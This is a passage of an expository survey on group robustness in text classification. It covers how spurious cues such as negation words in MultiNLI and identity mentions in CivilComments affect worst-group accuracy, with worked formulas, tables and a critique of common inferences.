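# MultiNLI, CivilComments and the Supreme Court corpus as tests of group robustness

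## Groups, spurious cues and worst-group accuracy

MultiNLI, CivilComments and the Supreme Court corpus (SCOTUS) are three collections of labelled English text. Researchers use them to test group robustness, which means whether a program that sorts texts into categories is accurate on each part of its data, not just overall. Such a program can get a high average score by relying on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer but isn't a good reason for it. In MultiNLI, which consists of sentence pairs, the suspect cue is a negation word such as "never". In CivilComments, a set of online comments, it is the mention of a demographic identity such as "Muslim" or "female". In SCOTUS, a set of court opinions, it is any text that reveals the ideological direction of the decision or the type of party responding.

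### Text classifiers and standard training

Text classification means assigning each text to one category from a fixed list. Most experiments on these three datasets start from the same neural network, BERT, or a close relative. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the network in two steps. In pretraining, which needs no human labels, they hid 15% of the word pieces in a corpus of 3.3 billion words (books and English Wikipedia) and trained the network to predict them from the text on both sides. In fine-tuning, they added an output layer that gives a score to each possible label and adjusted all the network's parameters on labelled examples for a particular task. The smaller of their two models has 110 million parameters. For a task with three labels, the output layer adds only 2,304 weights, so nearly all of the classifier's parameters start fine-tuning with values learned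 in pretraining.

Large language models can also classify text from a written instruction, without fine-tuning. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) found that they often match or beat fine-tuned BERT-like models, though the smaller models remain more practical for labelling text in bulk. Cost is a large part of the reason. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) found that on four English benchmarks, fine-tuned models achieved competitive scores with one to two orders of magnitude lower cost and latency than prompting GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but BERT-sized classifiers are still reasonable to study.

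Fine-tuning needs a rule for what counts as a better model. The standard rule is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM: choose the parameters that make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th text, $y_i$ for its correct label, $n$ for the number of training examples and $\theta$ for the parameters. Then

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

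where the loss $\ell$ is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. "Standard training" will mean ERM from here on.

Every example has the same weight in this sum, $1/n$. If one kind of example makes up 2% of the training set, it supplies 2% of the terms, so a model can do badly on it while adding little to the sum. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), explains that ERM therefore tends to produce a model that prioritizes an incidental feature when that feature correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the real grounds for the label.

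### Labels, attributes and groups

The label is the answer the model must predict, such as "contradiction" or "toxic". An attribute is another annotated property of the example, such as "contains a negation word". Researchers use the attribute to sort examples, but the model does not receive it as an input.

The model receives the text, which may contain a cue, a feature that carries the attribute and that the model could pick up. In MultiNLI, the attribute and the cue are nearly the same, because the attribute is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence. In SCOTUS, they differ. The attribute is the liberal or conservative code that the Supreme Court Database, a catalogue of the court's cases, gives each decision, and no fixed list of words in the opinion corresponds to that code.

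A group (or subgroup) is the set of examples that share one label and one attribute value:

$$g = (y, a), \qquad \text{number of groups} = |\mathcal{Y}| \times |\mathcal{A}|$$

with $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of labels and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of attribute values. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided MultiNLI this way. Three labels and two attribute values give six groups, and the smallest (the first sentence entails the second, and the second contains a negation word) holds 1,521 of 206,175 training examples, or 0.7%. The same paper trains models for the worst group directly, a method called group DRO.

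The comments in CivilComments can be grouped in two ways. The first combines the toxicity label with whether a comment mentions any of eight listed identities, which gives four groups. The second combines the label with each identity separately, which gives sixteen. These sixteen groups can overlap, as Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues point out in *Just Train Twice* (2021). For example, a comment about Muslim women belongs to a group for "Muslim" and a group for "female".

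In this literature, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between an attribute and the label that holds in the training data but is not a sound reason for the label. Eisenstein's *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes spurious features as "useful in the training data but unreliable in general". Statisticians use the term more narrowly, for a correlation without causation that arises by chance or through a third variable. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) studied how machine-learning researchers use the term and found that very few of the papers they coded relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, a human would not use it, or using it would do social harm.

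These objections do not apply equally to the three datasets. A classifier that marks comments as toxic because they mention Muslims does harm whether or not the correlation persists in new data. Negation words are a harder case because they often affect the right answer. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give the pair "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and "The differential will not grow". The second sentence contradicts the first only because of the "not", so even an ideal reader depends on that word. It would still be wrong to treat a negation word as sufficient and answer "contradiction" whenever one appears.

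### Average and worst-group accuracy

Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the model's prediction for test example $i$, let $N$ be the number of test examples and $N_g$ the number in group $g$, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Average accuracy and the accuracy within one group are

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i], \qquad \text{Acc}_g = \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

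and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the group accuracies:

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g} \text{Acc}_g$$

When the groups do not overlap, average accuracy is the sum of the group accuracies weighted by group size, $\sum_g (N_g/N)\,\text{Acc}_g$. A tiny group therefore has little effect on the average, no matter how badly the model does on it, but it can determine worst-group accuracy on its own.

Suppose a company wants to sort 1,000 customer messages into complaints and other messages. The attribute is whether a message contains the word "refund". One model almost always labels messages with the word as complaints and messages without it as other. A second model uses the rest of the message and is right 90% of the time in every group.

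| Group | Messages | Correct, cue-following model | Correct, content-reading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint, with "refund" | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Complaint, without "refund" | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Other, without "refund" | 480 | 480 | 432 |
| Other, with "refund" | 20 | 1 | 18 |
| All messages | 1,000 | 936 | 900 |

The cue-following model has an average accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 90% for the other model, but its worst-group accuracy is 5%, compared with 90%. If next year's customers write "refund" more often in messages that are not complaints, the cue-following model's average accuracy will fall, while the other model's should stay near 90%.

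Real gaps are usually less extreme but still large. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues measured a standard-trained model's accuracy on CivilComments at 92.2% on average and 56.0% in the worst of the sixteen groups.

Some work on SCOTUS reports macro-F1 instead of accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's predictions of a label that are right) and recall (the share of that label's true examples that the model finds). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022), the benchmark suite that supplies the SCOTUS task, reports one macro-F1 for all liberal decisions and another for all conservative ones. Each of its groups therefore pools every label under one attribute value, so its worst-group figures are not directly comparable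 with worst-group accuracy as defined above.

### Correlation, group gap and reliance

Three claims tend to run together in discussions of these benchmarks, and each needs different evidence.

One claim is that the cue correlates with the label, which anyone can check by counting examples in the dataset, without a model. In the invented example, 450 of the 470 messages with "refund" are complaints, against 50 of the 530 without it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that the odds that a MultiNLI pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high with the word "never" as without it. They add that this figure alone does not show whether a BERT model trained on the data relies on the word.

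Another claim is that a model is less accurate in some group than it is on average. We call this a group gap. The claim is about one model's errors on one test set, and we can establish it by measuring the model's accuracy in each group.

A model relies on a cue if its prediction depends on that cue. The direct way to check is to change the cue without changing the correct label, and see whether the prediction changes. For example, replacing "refund" with "money back" in a complaint makes a model that relies on "refund" switch its answer from "complaint" to "other", although the message is still a complaint.

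Many researchers infer that a model relies on spurious correlations from a gap between its average and worst-group accuracy. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), for instance, treats a significant drop as a "strong indicator" of such reliance. This seems fair, because a model that follows a misleading cue will fail where the cue misleads. But the gap does not prove reliance, since other things can produce it.

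Add a third model to the customer messages. It ignores the word "refund" entirely and reacts to descriptions of faulty goods. The 20 "other" messages that contain "refund" happen to be thank-you notes, in which customers retell the whole story of the broken kettle before thanking the company for their money. The model takes 19 of them for complaints. Elsewhere it gets 935 of 980 messages right. Its average accuracy is 93.6% and its worst-group accuracy 5%, exactly the scores of the cue-following model, and yet no edit to the word "refund" would change a single prediction. (The full list of group accuracies might raise a doubt, because this model can do well on complaints without "refund", where the cue-follower gets only 10%. Papers that print only the average and the worst group leave that out.)

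Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even a predictor that makes the best possible use of its inputs will not in general have equal error rates across subgroups, because the subgroups differ. Their result covers error rates within each label, which are the rates compared when groups are defined by label and attribute.

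*WILDS* describes a case of this kind in New York police records, where the task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups. Training models specifically on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, the groups with the worst results, did not narrow the gap. These groups already made up more than 90% of the stops. *WILDS* attributes the gap to noisier data for some groups, possibly caused by biased policing.

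It is somewhat safer to make the opposite inference, that a classifier with a high worst-group score relies little on the spurious cue. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) makes this inference for CivilComments, where a classifier that marked every comment mentioning an identity as toxic would get all the harmless ones wrong. The inference holds only for annotated attributes.

### The three datasets side by side

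*Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto, 2024) reports one set of experiments on all three datasets, and the table follows its versions of them. Its SCOTUS task has 11 issue areas (the broad legal topic of a case), compared with the 14 listed by Chalkidis and colleagues. It uses decision direction as the attribute and leaves out the type of respondent. The datasets differ most in the size of their smallest training group, which has 12,731 examples in CivilComments (with four groups), 1,521 in MultiNLI and 29 in SCOTUS.

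| Dataset | Task | Labels | Attribute | Groups | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Decide how a second sentence relates to a first | Contradiction, entailment, neutral | Negation word in the second sentence | 6 | 206,175 |
| CivilComments | Decide whether an online comment is toxic | Toxic, not toxic | Mention of a listed demographic identity | 4 (16 with identities taken separately) | 269,038 |
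| SCOTUS | Identify the issue area of a Supreme Court opinion | 11 issue areas | Decision direction, liberal or conservative | 22 | 7,417 |

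## MultiNLI: negation words and the contradiction label

MultiNLI is a corpus for natural language inference, the task of deciding what one sentence implies about another. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to treat the premise as true. The right answer is "entailment" if the hypothesis must then be true, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, give these examples from the corpus:

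| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. | Entailment |
| I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. | Neutral |
| Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. | Contradiction |

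The correct label is not always clear. Four people later relabelled each of these pairs. All four agreed on the first, but one marked the second as entailment (lacto-vegetarians do eat dairy) and one marked the third as neutral.

### How crowd workers wrote the hypotheses

The older Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) takes all its premises from image captions, so its sentences are short and concrete. Williams and colleagues kept SNLI's procedure but drew their premises from ten genres of American English. Nine come from the Open American National Corpus, a free collection that includes government reports, travel guides, magazine articles and transcribed phone calls, and the tenth is fiction.

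For MultiNLI, 387 paid crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, three for each premise. For most non-fiction genres, the instructions asked for one sentence that is "definitely correct" about the situation in the premise, one that "might be correct" and one that is "definitely incorrect". These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses. The procedure produced about 433,000 pairs, with the three labels almost equally common.

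For the development and test pairs, four more workers each chose a label without knowing which one the writer intended, and the majority of the five votes became the official label. The majority disagreed with the writer on 5.6% of these pairs, and no label got three votes on another 1.8%. The training pairs did not go through this check. Their labels are just the ones the writers intended, so a similar share of them is probably wrong or debatable.

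### Predicting the label without the premise

A quick way to write a definitely incorrect sentence is to negate the premise. For an SNLI premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) give this example in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They call such patterns annotation artefacts, meaning regularities that come from how people produced the examples.

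The other labels have artefacts too. For entailments, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses, they added a cause or purpose that the premise doesn't mention. The SNLI instructions may have encouraged both habits. The sample premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers were "There are animals outdoors" for entailment and a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick" for neutral. The sample contradiction described the pets on a couch and contained no negation, so workers probably started using negation on their own.

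To find the words most typical of each label, Gururangan and colleagues computed pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

This measure is zero when the word and the label are independent and positive when they occur together more often than chance. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong indicators of contradiction. However, none of the indicators is common. Each of the top five for contradiction in MultiNLI appears in 0.1% to 7.6% of the contradiction hypotheses.

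They then trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, using fastText, a simple program that looks only at which words and word pairs occur in a text. Without the premise, nobody could solve the task as intended, so a classifier should do no better than always giving the most common answer.

| Test set | Always the most common label | Hypothesis only (fastText) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
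| MultiNLI, genres that appear in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The classifier loses only 1.6 points on genres it was not trained on. This suggests that the artefacts come mostly from the workers' habits rather than from the source texts.

The problem persists in SNLI with newer networks. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, on SNLI. The model reached 89.4% accuracy when trained on both sentences and 61.6% when trained on the hypothesis alone. The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in SNLI's training hypotheses, always labeled contradiction. Román Jaimes argues for comparing a model's accuracy with the hypothesis-only score, since anything below that score probably reflects spurious correlations.

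That seems like a sensible baseline, but it doesn't measure how much the two-sentence model relies on artefacts. A model could answer the same 61.6% of pairs correctly by comparing the sentences. The baseline also depends on the classifier, since fastText had already scored 67.0% on SNLI in 2018.

Gururangan and colleagues tested reliance somewhat more directly. They called a test pair "easy" if fastText classified it correctly from the hypothesis alone and "hard" otherwise, then tested three networks that read both sentences. On the MultiNLI genres that appear in training, the best of the three scored 87.6% on easy pairs and 64.1% on hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap is consistent with this, though hard pairs might also be harder for other reasons. A model that used only fastText's patterns would score 0% on the hard pairs, so the network must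 have been getting a lot from the premise.

Deleting the easy pairs from the training data would not fix the problem. If we remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in entailment and neutral hypotheses and becomes a misleading sign of those labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing artefacts across labels. They also point out that an artefact doesn't make any individual example incorrect, because the problem is how often each kind of example occurs.

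### Six groups from four words

Sagawa and colleagues turned the finding about negation into a test of group robustness. They divided the data into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Gee and colleagues list the number of training pairs in each group, and the totals and percentages below follow from those counts.

| Label | No negation word | Negation word | Total |
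|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 | 68,656 |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 | 68,897 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 | 68,622 |
| All pairs | 191,504 | 14,671 | 206,175 |
| Share that are contradictions | 30.0% | 76.1% | 33.3% |

A hypothesis with one of the four negation words is a contradiction about 76% of the time, compared with 30% for other hypotheses. The correlation is strong but applies to few examples. Only 7% of hypotheses contain a negation word, and 84% of contradictions have none.

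A rule that answers "contradiction" whenever one of the four words appears and "entailment" otherwise gets 11,158 + 67,376 = 78,534 pairs right, or 38.1%. Always answering "entailment" gets 33.4%, so the four words add less than 5 points, whereas fastText gained 17 to 19 points over its baseline by using the whole hypothesis. Most of what a classifier can learn from MultiNLI hypotheses alone must therefore come from artefacts that the six groups don't track.

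Sagawa and colleagues made their own split of MultiNLI because the official test labels are secret and the online leaderboard does not give accuracy by group. They pooled the official training and development sets, dropped the pairs without an agreed label, shuffled the remaining 412,349 and put 50% into training, 20% into validation and 30% into testing. Their training set therefore has 206,175 pairs, compared with 392,702 in the official one.

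The test set is large so that accuracy in the rare groups can be measured. The official development set of 20,000 pairs would contain only about 150 entailments with a negation word, while the new test set contains 886. If a model's true accuracy in that group is 80%, the standard error of the estimate falls from about 3.3 percentage points to 1.3.

A drawback of the new split is that the same premise can occur in both training and testing with different hypotheses, because individual pairs were shuffled. Williams and colleagues had kept every premise within a single set. Another drawback is that the training data now includes genres that the official split kept out of training.

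Standard models tend to do worst on neutral hypotheses with a negation word, even though entailments with a negation word are the smallest group. *Just Train Twice* reports that a standard-trained BERT has its lowest accuracy of any group, 67.9%, on these neutral hypotheses, compared with 80.4% on entailments with a negation word and 94.5% on contradictions with one. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) also reports that neutral with negation tends to be the worst group.

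This pattern is roughly what we would expect from a model that tends to predict "contradiction" when there is a negation word. The same tendency would explain why contradictions without a negation word are the second-worst group, at 77.0%. It doesn't explain why the model does so much worse on neutral pairs than on entailments. Perhaps "definitely incorrect" and "might be correct" are harder to tell apart, whether or not the hypothesis contains a negation.

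### Negations outside the list

The four words leave out "not", "n't", "none", "neither", "nor" and "without". The contradiction about the first girlfriend contains "didn't" but none of the four words, so it belongs to the "no negation word" group. Researchers who use the grouping can overlook these omissions. *Just Train Twice* gives "Neither Vrenna nor myself have ever fought him" as an example of a hypothesis with negation, though it contains none of the four words.

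Williams and colleagues had used a much broader definition of negation, based on an automatic parser's output. By that definition, 31% of the development pairs contain a negation, and 48% of those pairs are contradictions. Some of these negations may be in the premise, so the figures are not directly comparable with 7% and 76%. The four-word list seems to cover the small part of English negation most strongly linked to contradiction.

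Some later work uses longer lists. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi, 2022) uses 17 words, including "not", "neither", "none", "refuse", "fail" and "only". With this list, neutral hypotheses with negation make up about 3.5% of the paper's test set, compared with 0.9% of Sagawa and colleagues' test set. Accuracy for "neutral with negation" on MultiNLI can therefore refer to quite different sets of sentences in different papers.

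The omissions also make some errors harder to detect from the six groups' accuracies. A model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction will make mistakes on neutral hypotheses that contain "not", but these fall in the group "neutral, no negation word", which has 39,930 test pairs. Most of those pairs contain no negation at all, so the mistakes will lower the group's accuracy only a little, and worst-group accuracy may not change.

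Wrong labels are a separate problem. Chen and colleagues used a statistical method to flag unusual MultiNLI training examples, then read 100 flagged examples and 100 unflagged ones. They found 10 labelling errors in the first sample and 4 in the second. In one of the errors, the premise says that, according to Larry Gentilello, no promising treatments exist, and the hypothesis says that he "asserted that effective treatments already exist". The official label is entailment. Their model correctly predicted contradiction, but this would count as a mistake on the benchmark. The hypothesis also contains "not", so under the 17-word list the mistake would look like over-reliance on negation.

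### Word overlap and the HANS test

Researchers have also found that word overlap between premise and hypothesis correlates with entailment in MultiNLI. A worker can write a true sentence by deleting part of the premise. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradiction hypotheses. They saw a similar trend in MultiNLI.

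Word overlap fails as a cue for entailment when rearranging the words changes the meaning. "The nurse was thanked by the pilot" does not entail "The nurse thanked the pilot", although every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set in which every hypothesis uses only words from its premise and the premise entails the hypothesis in exactly half of the pairs. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap therefore scores 50%.

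In *AGRO*, Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022) trained DeBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on MultiNLI in the standard way. It scored 87.0% on the MultiNLI evaluation set and 74.6% on HANS. Within MultiNLI, its accuracy was 75.8% on the weak group they tracked for negation but 45.5% on the one they tracked for word overlap. When they used group DRO to train against the negation cue, accuracy on the overlap group was no better, at 43.1%.

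On these numbers, word overlap causes this model much more trouble than negation, and evaluating it on the six standard groups can't reveal this. There are probably other cues too. Paranjape and colleagues also trained a second network to search for groups with many errors, then asked people to edit examples from those groups to change the model's answer. The edits suggested links between antonyms and the contradiction label, and between qualifiers such as "only" or "solely" and the neutral label.

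### Is negation a spurious cue at all?

Negation is an odd choice for a spurious cue because it often changes the right answer. The premise "The shop was full of customers" entails "Somebody was in the shop" but contradicts "Nobody was in the shop".

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, nevertheless count the correlation as spurious, along with every other correlation between a single word and a label. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no word should carry information about the label on its own:

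$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|} \quad \text{for every label } y \text{ and every word } x_i$$

They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. Their main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually accompanies praise, but a competent reader knows it can occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence and judges the review as a whole. They say the same of "not" in natural language inference, where they find it "surprising and problematic" if the word strongly predicts the label.

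They also model how a dataset drifts away from this condition. Suppose there are two equally likely labels, and a writer drafts examples that contain a certain word. The writer keeps every draft with the favoured label but discards drafts with the other label with probability $r$. For each favoured example that survives, $1-r$ of the others survive, so the favoured label's share among examples with the word is

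$$\frac{1}{1 + (1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

With no bias the share is 50%, and it approaches 100% as $r$ approaches 1. The same reasoning for three labels gives $1/(3-2r)$. MultiNLI's 76% corresponds to $r \approx 0.84$, as if workers had thrown away about five in six of the entailment and neutral drafts that contained a negation word. Gardner and colleagues intend the model to approximate the outcome, not to describe how people write. Collecting more data from the same workers doesn't change the share.

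To decide whether a word is an artefact, they test whether its label share $\hat{p}$ differs from the unbiased share $p_0$ by more than chance allows, given that the word occurs $n$ times:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

With a strict correction for testing SNLI's 28,000 words at once, the threshold for $z$ is about 5. If we treat MultiNLI's four negation words as a single feature, with $\hat{p} = 0.76$, $p_0 = 1/3$ and $n = 14{,}671$, then $z$ is about 110. But any word that occurs this often would cross the threshold if just over 35% of its examples had the same label, so the definition covers a great many ordinary words. In SNLI, the words with the highest $z$ for the neutral label are "for" and "to".

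These weaker correlations seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues took a network trained on SNLI and gave it single-word inputs. Its predicted probability of contradiction was on average 12.5 percentage points higher for words with a high $z$ for contradiction than for words with a low $z$.

Eisenstein objects in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this treats all correlations alike. He calls a feature informative if knowing it changes how likely each label is, which is what Gardner and colleagues test for. The label is invariant to a feature if changing the feature would leave the correct label the same. An informative feature is especially worrying when the label is also invariant to it, because correlations without a causal basis often fail to carry over to other kinds of text. A director's name in a film review is an example, since swapping the name would not change the review's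 sentiment. Removing a negation word, by contrast, often changes the correct label.

Joshi and colleagues make this precise with two quantities from the theory of causation. Let $X = 1$ mean that the hypothesis contains a negation, let $y$ be the label "contradiction", and let $Y_{X=0}$ and $Y_{X=1}$ be the labels that a pair would have without and with the negation. The probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency are

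$$\text{PN} = P(Y_{X=0} \neq y \mid X = 1,\, Y = y), \qquad \text{PS} = P(Y_{X=1} = y \mid X = 0,\, Y \neq y)$$

PN is the chance that a contradiction with a negation would stop being one if we removed the negation. PS is the chance that adding a negation to some other pair would turn it into a contradiction. In the full shop example, "nobody" is necessary, but it isn't sufficient in general, because "Nobody was in the shop" follows from "The shop was empty". Joshi and colleagues argue that features with a high PN are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones. They think it's wrong to demand that a model's predictions stay the same when such a feature changes, or that the feature be uninformative, since the label does depend on it.

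I think both sides are partly right, because the correlation comes both from the word's meaning, which is the same everywhere, and from how often crowd workers used the word to write contradictions. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words correlate with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. A model that has learned what "nobody" means can use that knowledge on any text, but one that has learned the 76% proportion will make mistakes when that proportion changes.

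The benchmark assumes only that a negation word alone should not settle the label, which nobody in this dispute denies. Negation can still be relevant. The six groups fit this assumption fairly well, because a model needs to be right about contradictions, entailments and neutral pairs that contain a negation word to get a high worst-group score. A model that ignored "nobody" would give the same answer for "Nobody was in the shop" and "Somebody was in the shop", and would fail in some of these groups too. The objection from Joshi and colleagues is therefore stronger against methods that train a model to disregard negation than against the grouping itself.

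## CivilComments: identity mentions and the toxic label

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released CivilComments, a dataset of public comments on news articles, in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. They define toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. Toxic comments mention demographic identities more often than non-toxic ones do, so a classifier can learn to treat such a mention as evidence of toxicity.

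### Harmless text with high toxicity scores

The worry came from Perspective, a classifier already in public use that gives any text a toxicity score. It is run by Jigsaw, the Google unit where Borkan and colleagues worked. Outside researchers and Jigsaw's own team found that the first version gave high scores to harmless text containing words such as "gay" and "transgender", so a website that hid high-scoring comments would have hidden ordinary remarks about gay people. Jigsaw's team traced much of the problem to the training data, in which comments with certain identity words were unusually often toxic, especially the short ones.

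To reduce the bias in a later version of Perspective, the team added harmless training comments that contained the affected words. Borkan and colleagues compared this version with the earlier one on real comments of under 100 characters and found improvement for most identities. The team had added no harmless comments for the identities that did not improve, such as Black and Asian. This pattern is some evidence that the model had learned the bias from the imbalance in its training data. On the full set of comments, most of which are longer, much less changed.

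According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay active until 31 December 2026 and then close. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for research that relied on Perspective as a measuring tool.

Toxicity classifiers can also treat comments differently depending on who wrote them. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) cites findings that Perspective tended to give higher toxicity scores to comments in African American English and was more likely to mark harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. CivilComments can't test for this because it records which identities a comment mentions, but not who wrote it.

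### From crowd ratings to yes-or-no labels

Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites, asked its users to help moderate. It shut down in 2017 and left its public comments as an open archive, according to *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification* (2019). Jigsaw then had crowd raters label about 1.8 million of these comments.

At least ten raters judged each comment, and more than 100 judged some of them, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). Each rater chose "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". The dataset gives the fraction of raters who considered the comment toxic, and researchers usually turn this into a label by cutting at one half:

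$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 \ (\text{toxic}) & \text{if at least half of the raters call comment } i \text{ toxic} \\ 0 \ (\text{not toxic}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) gives one toxic and one non-toxic example. A comment ending "Who would read a book by a woman." has a score of 0.83 and counts as toxic. "Why would you assume that the nurses in this story were women?" has a score of 0.0. Both mention women, so a classifier has to use the other words to tell them apart.

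For about 450,000 of the comments, raters also answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by picking from a list of identities. Borkan and colleagues preferred this to a keyword search because people can refer to an identity without using its usual name, as in "people who do not believe in any god". Unlike in MultiNLI, the cue therefore isn't a fixed list of words.

Borkan and colleagues used a model to preselect some of these 450,000 comments so that raters would often see mentions of identities. The sample is therefore not random, which probably explains why toxic comments are more common in it than in the full collection, where 8.0% are toxic.

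Most research on group robustness uses the version in *WILDS*, which keeps only the comments with identity annotations. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues used a majority vote for both the toxicity and identity ratings. They then randomly divided the news articles into three sets and put each comment in the same set as its article, so a model can't do well on the test comments just by remembering the discussion under a particular article. This gave 269,038 comments for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing.

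*WILDS* also reduced the identities to eight: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. "LGBTQ" combines five of the original categories, and "other religions" combines Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and any other religion. This was done so that every identity would have at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic test comments. But merging can hide a classifier's errors on a particular identity. Borkan and colleagues found that Jewish was among the identities with the strongest bias towards toxicity in Perspective, yet the *WILDS* version averages errors on comments about Jews with errors on comments about atheists, Buddhists and others. The eight also leave out some identities, such as Latino and Asian.

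### Sixteen overlapping groups

The grouping in *WILDS* treats each identity separately. Let $a_{ik} = 1$ if comment $i$ mentions identity $k$, and 0 otherwise. The sixteen groups are

$$G_{k,y} = \{\, i : a_{ik} = 1 \ \text{and} \ y_i = y \,\}, \qquad k = 1,\dots,8, \quad y \in \{0, 1\}$$

The groups overlap, so an error on a non-toxic comment that mentions both Christians and Muslims lowers the accuracy of two groups. Comments that mention none of the eight identities belong to no group. They make up about 60% of the training data and a similar share of the test data, so errors on most comments affect average accuracy but not worst-group accuracy.

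Koh, Sagawa and colleagues split the comments mentioning each identity into toxic and non-toxic groups, because a single accuracy figure for each identity could hide opposite kinds of error. A classifier might be equally accurate for two identities while flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other.

The test set shows how much the eight identities differ. The toxic shares below follow from the counts in *WILDS*.

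| Identity mentioned | Not toxic | Toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 12,101 | 1,260 | 9.4% |
| Female | 14,179 | 2,270 | 13.8% |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 520 | 14.9% |
| Male | 12,092 | 2,203 | 15.4% |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 1,627 | 23.3% |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 1,216 | 27.5% |
| White | 5,723 | 2,246 | 28.2% |
| Black | 3,335 | 1,537 | 31.5% |

Comments that mention Black or White people are about three times as likely to be toxic as those that mention Christians. The toxicity isn't necessarily aimed at the identity mentioned. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), which uses CivilComments as one of its test cases, notes that the annotations mean only that a comment is toxic and refers to the identity. Hostile arguments about race that mention both White and Black people may partly explain the high rate for comments that mention White people.

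### Four groups by any mention

The other grouping asks only whether a comment mentions at least one of the eight identities:

$$a_i = \max_{k} a_{ik}, \qquad g_i = (y_i, a_i)$$

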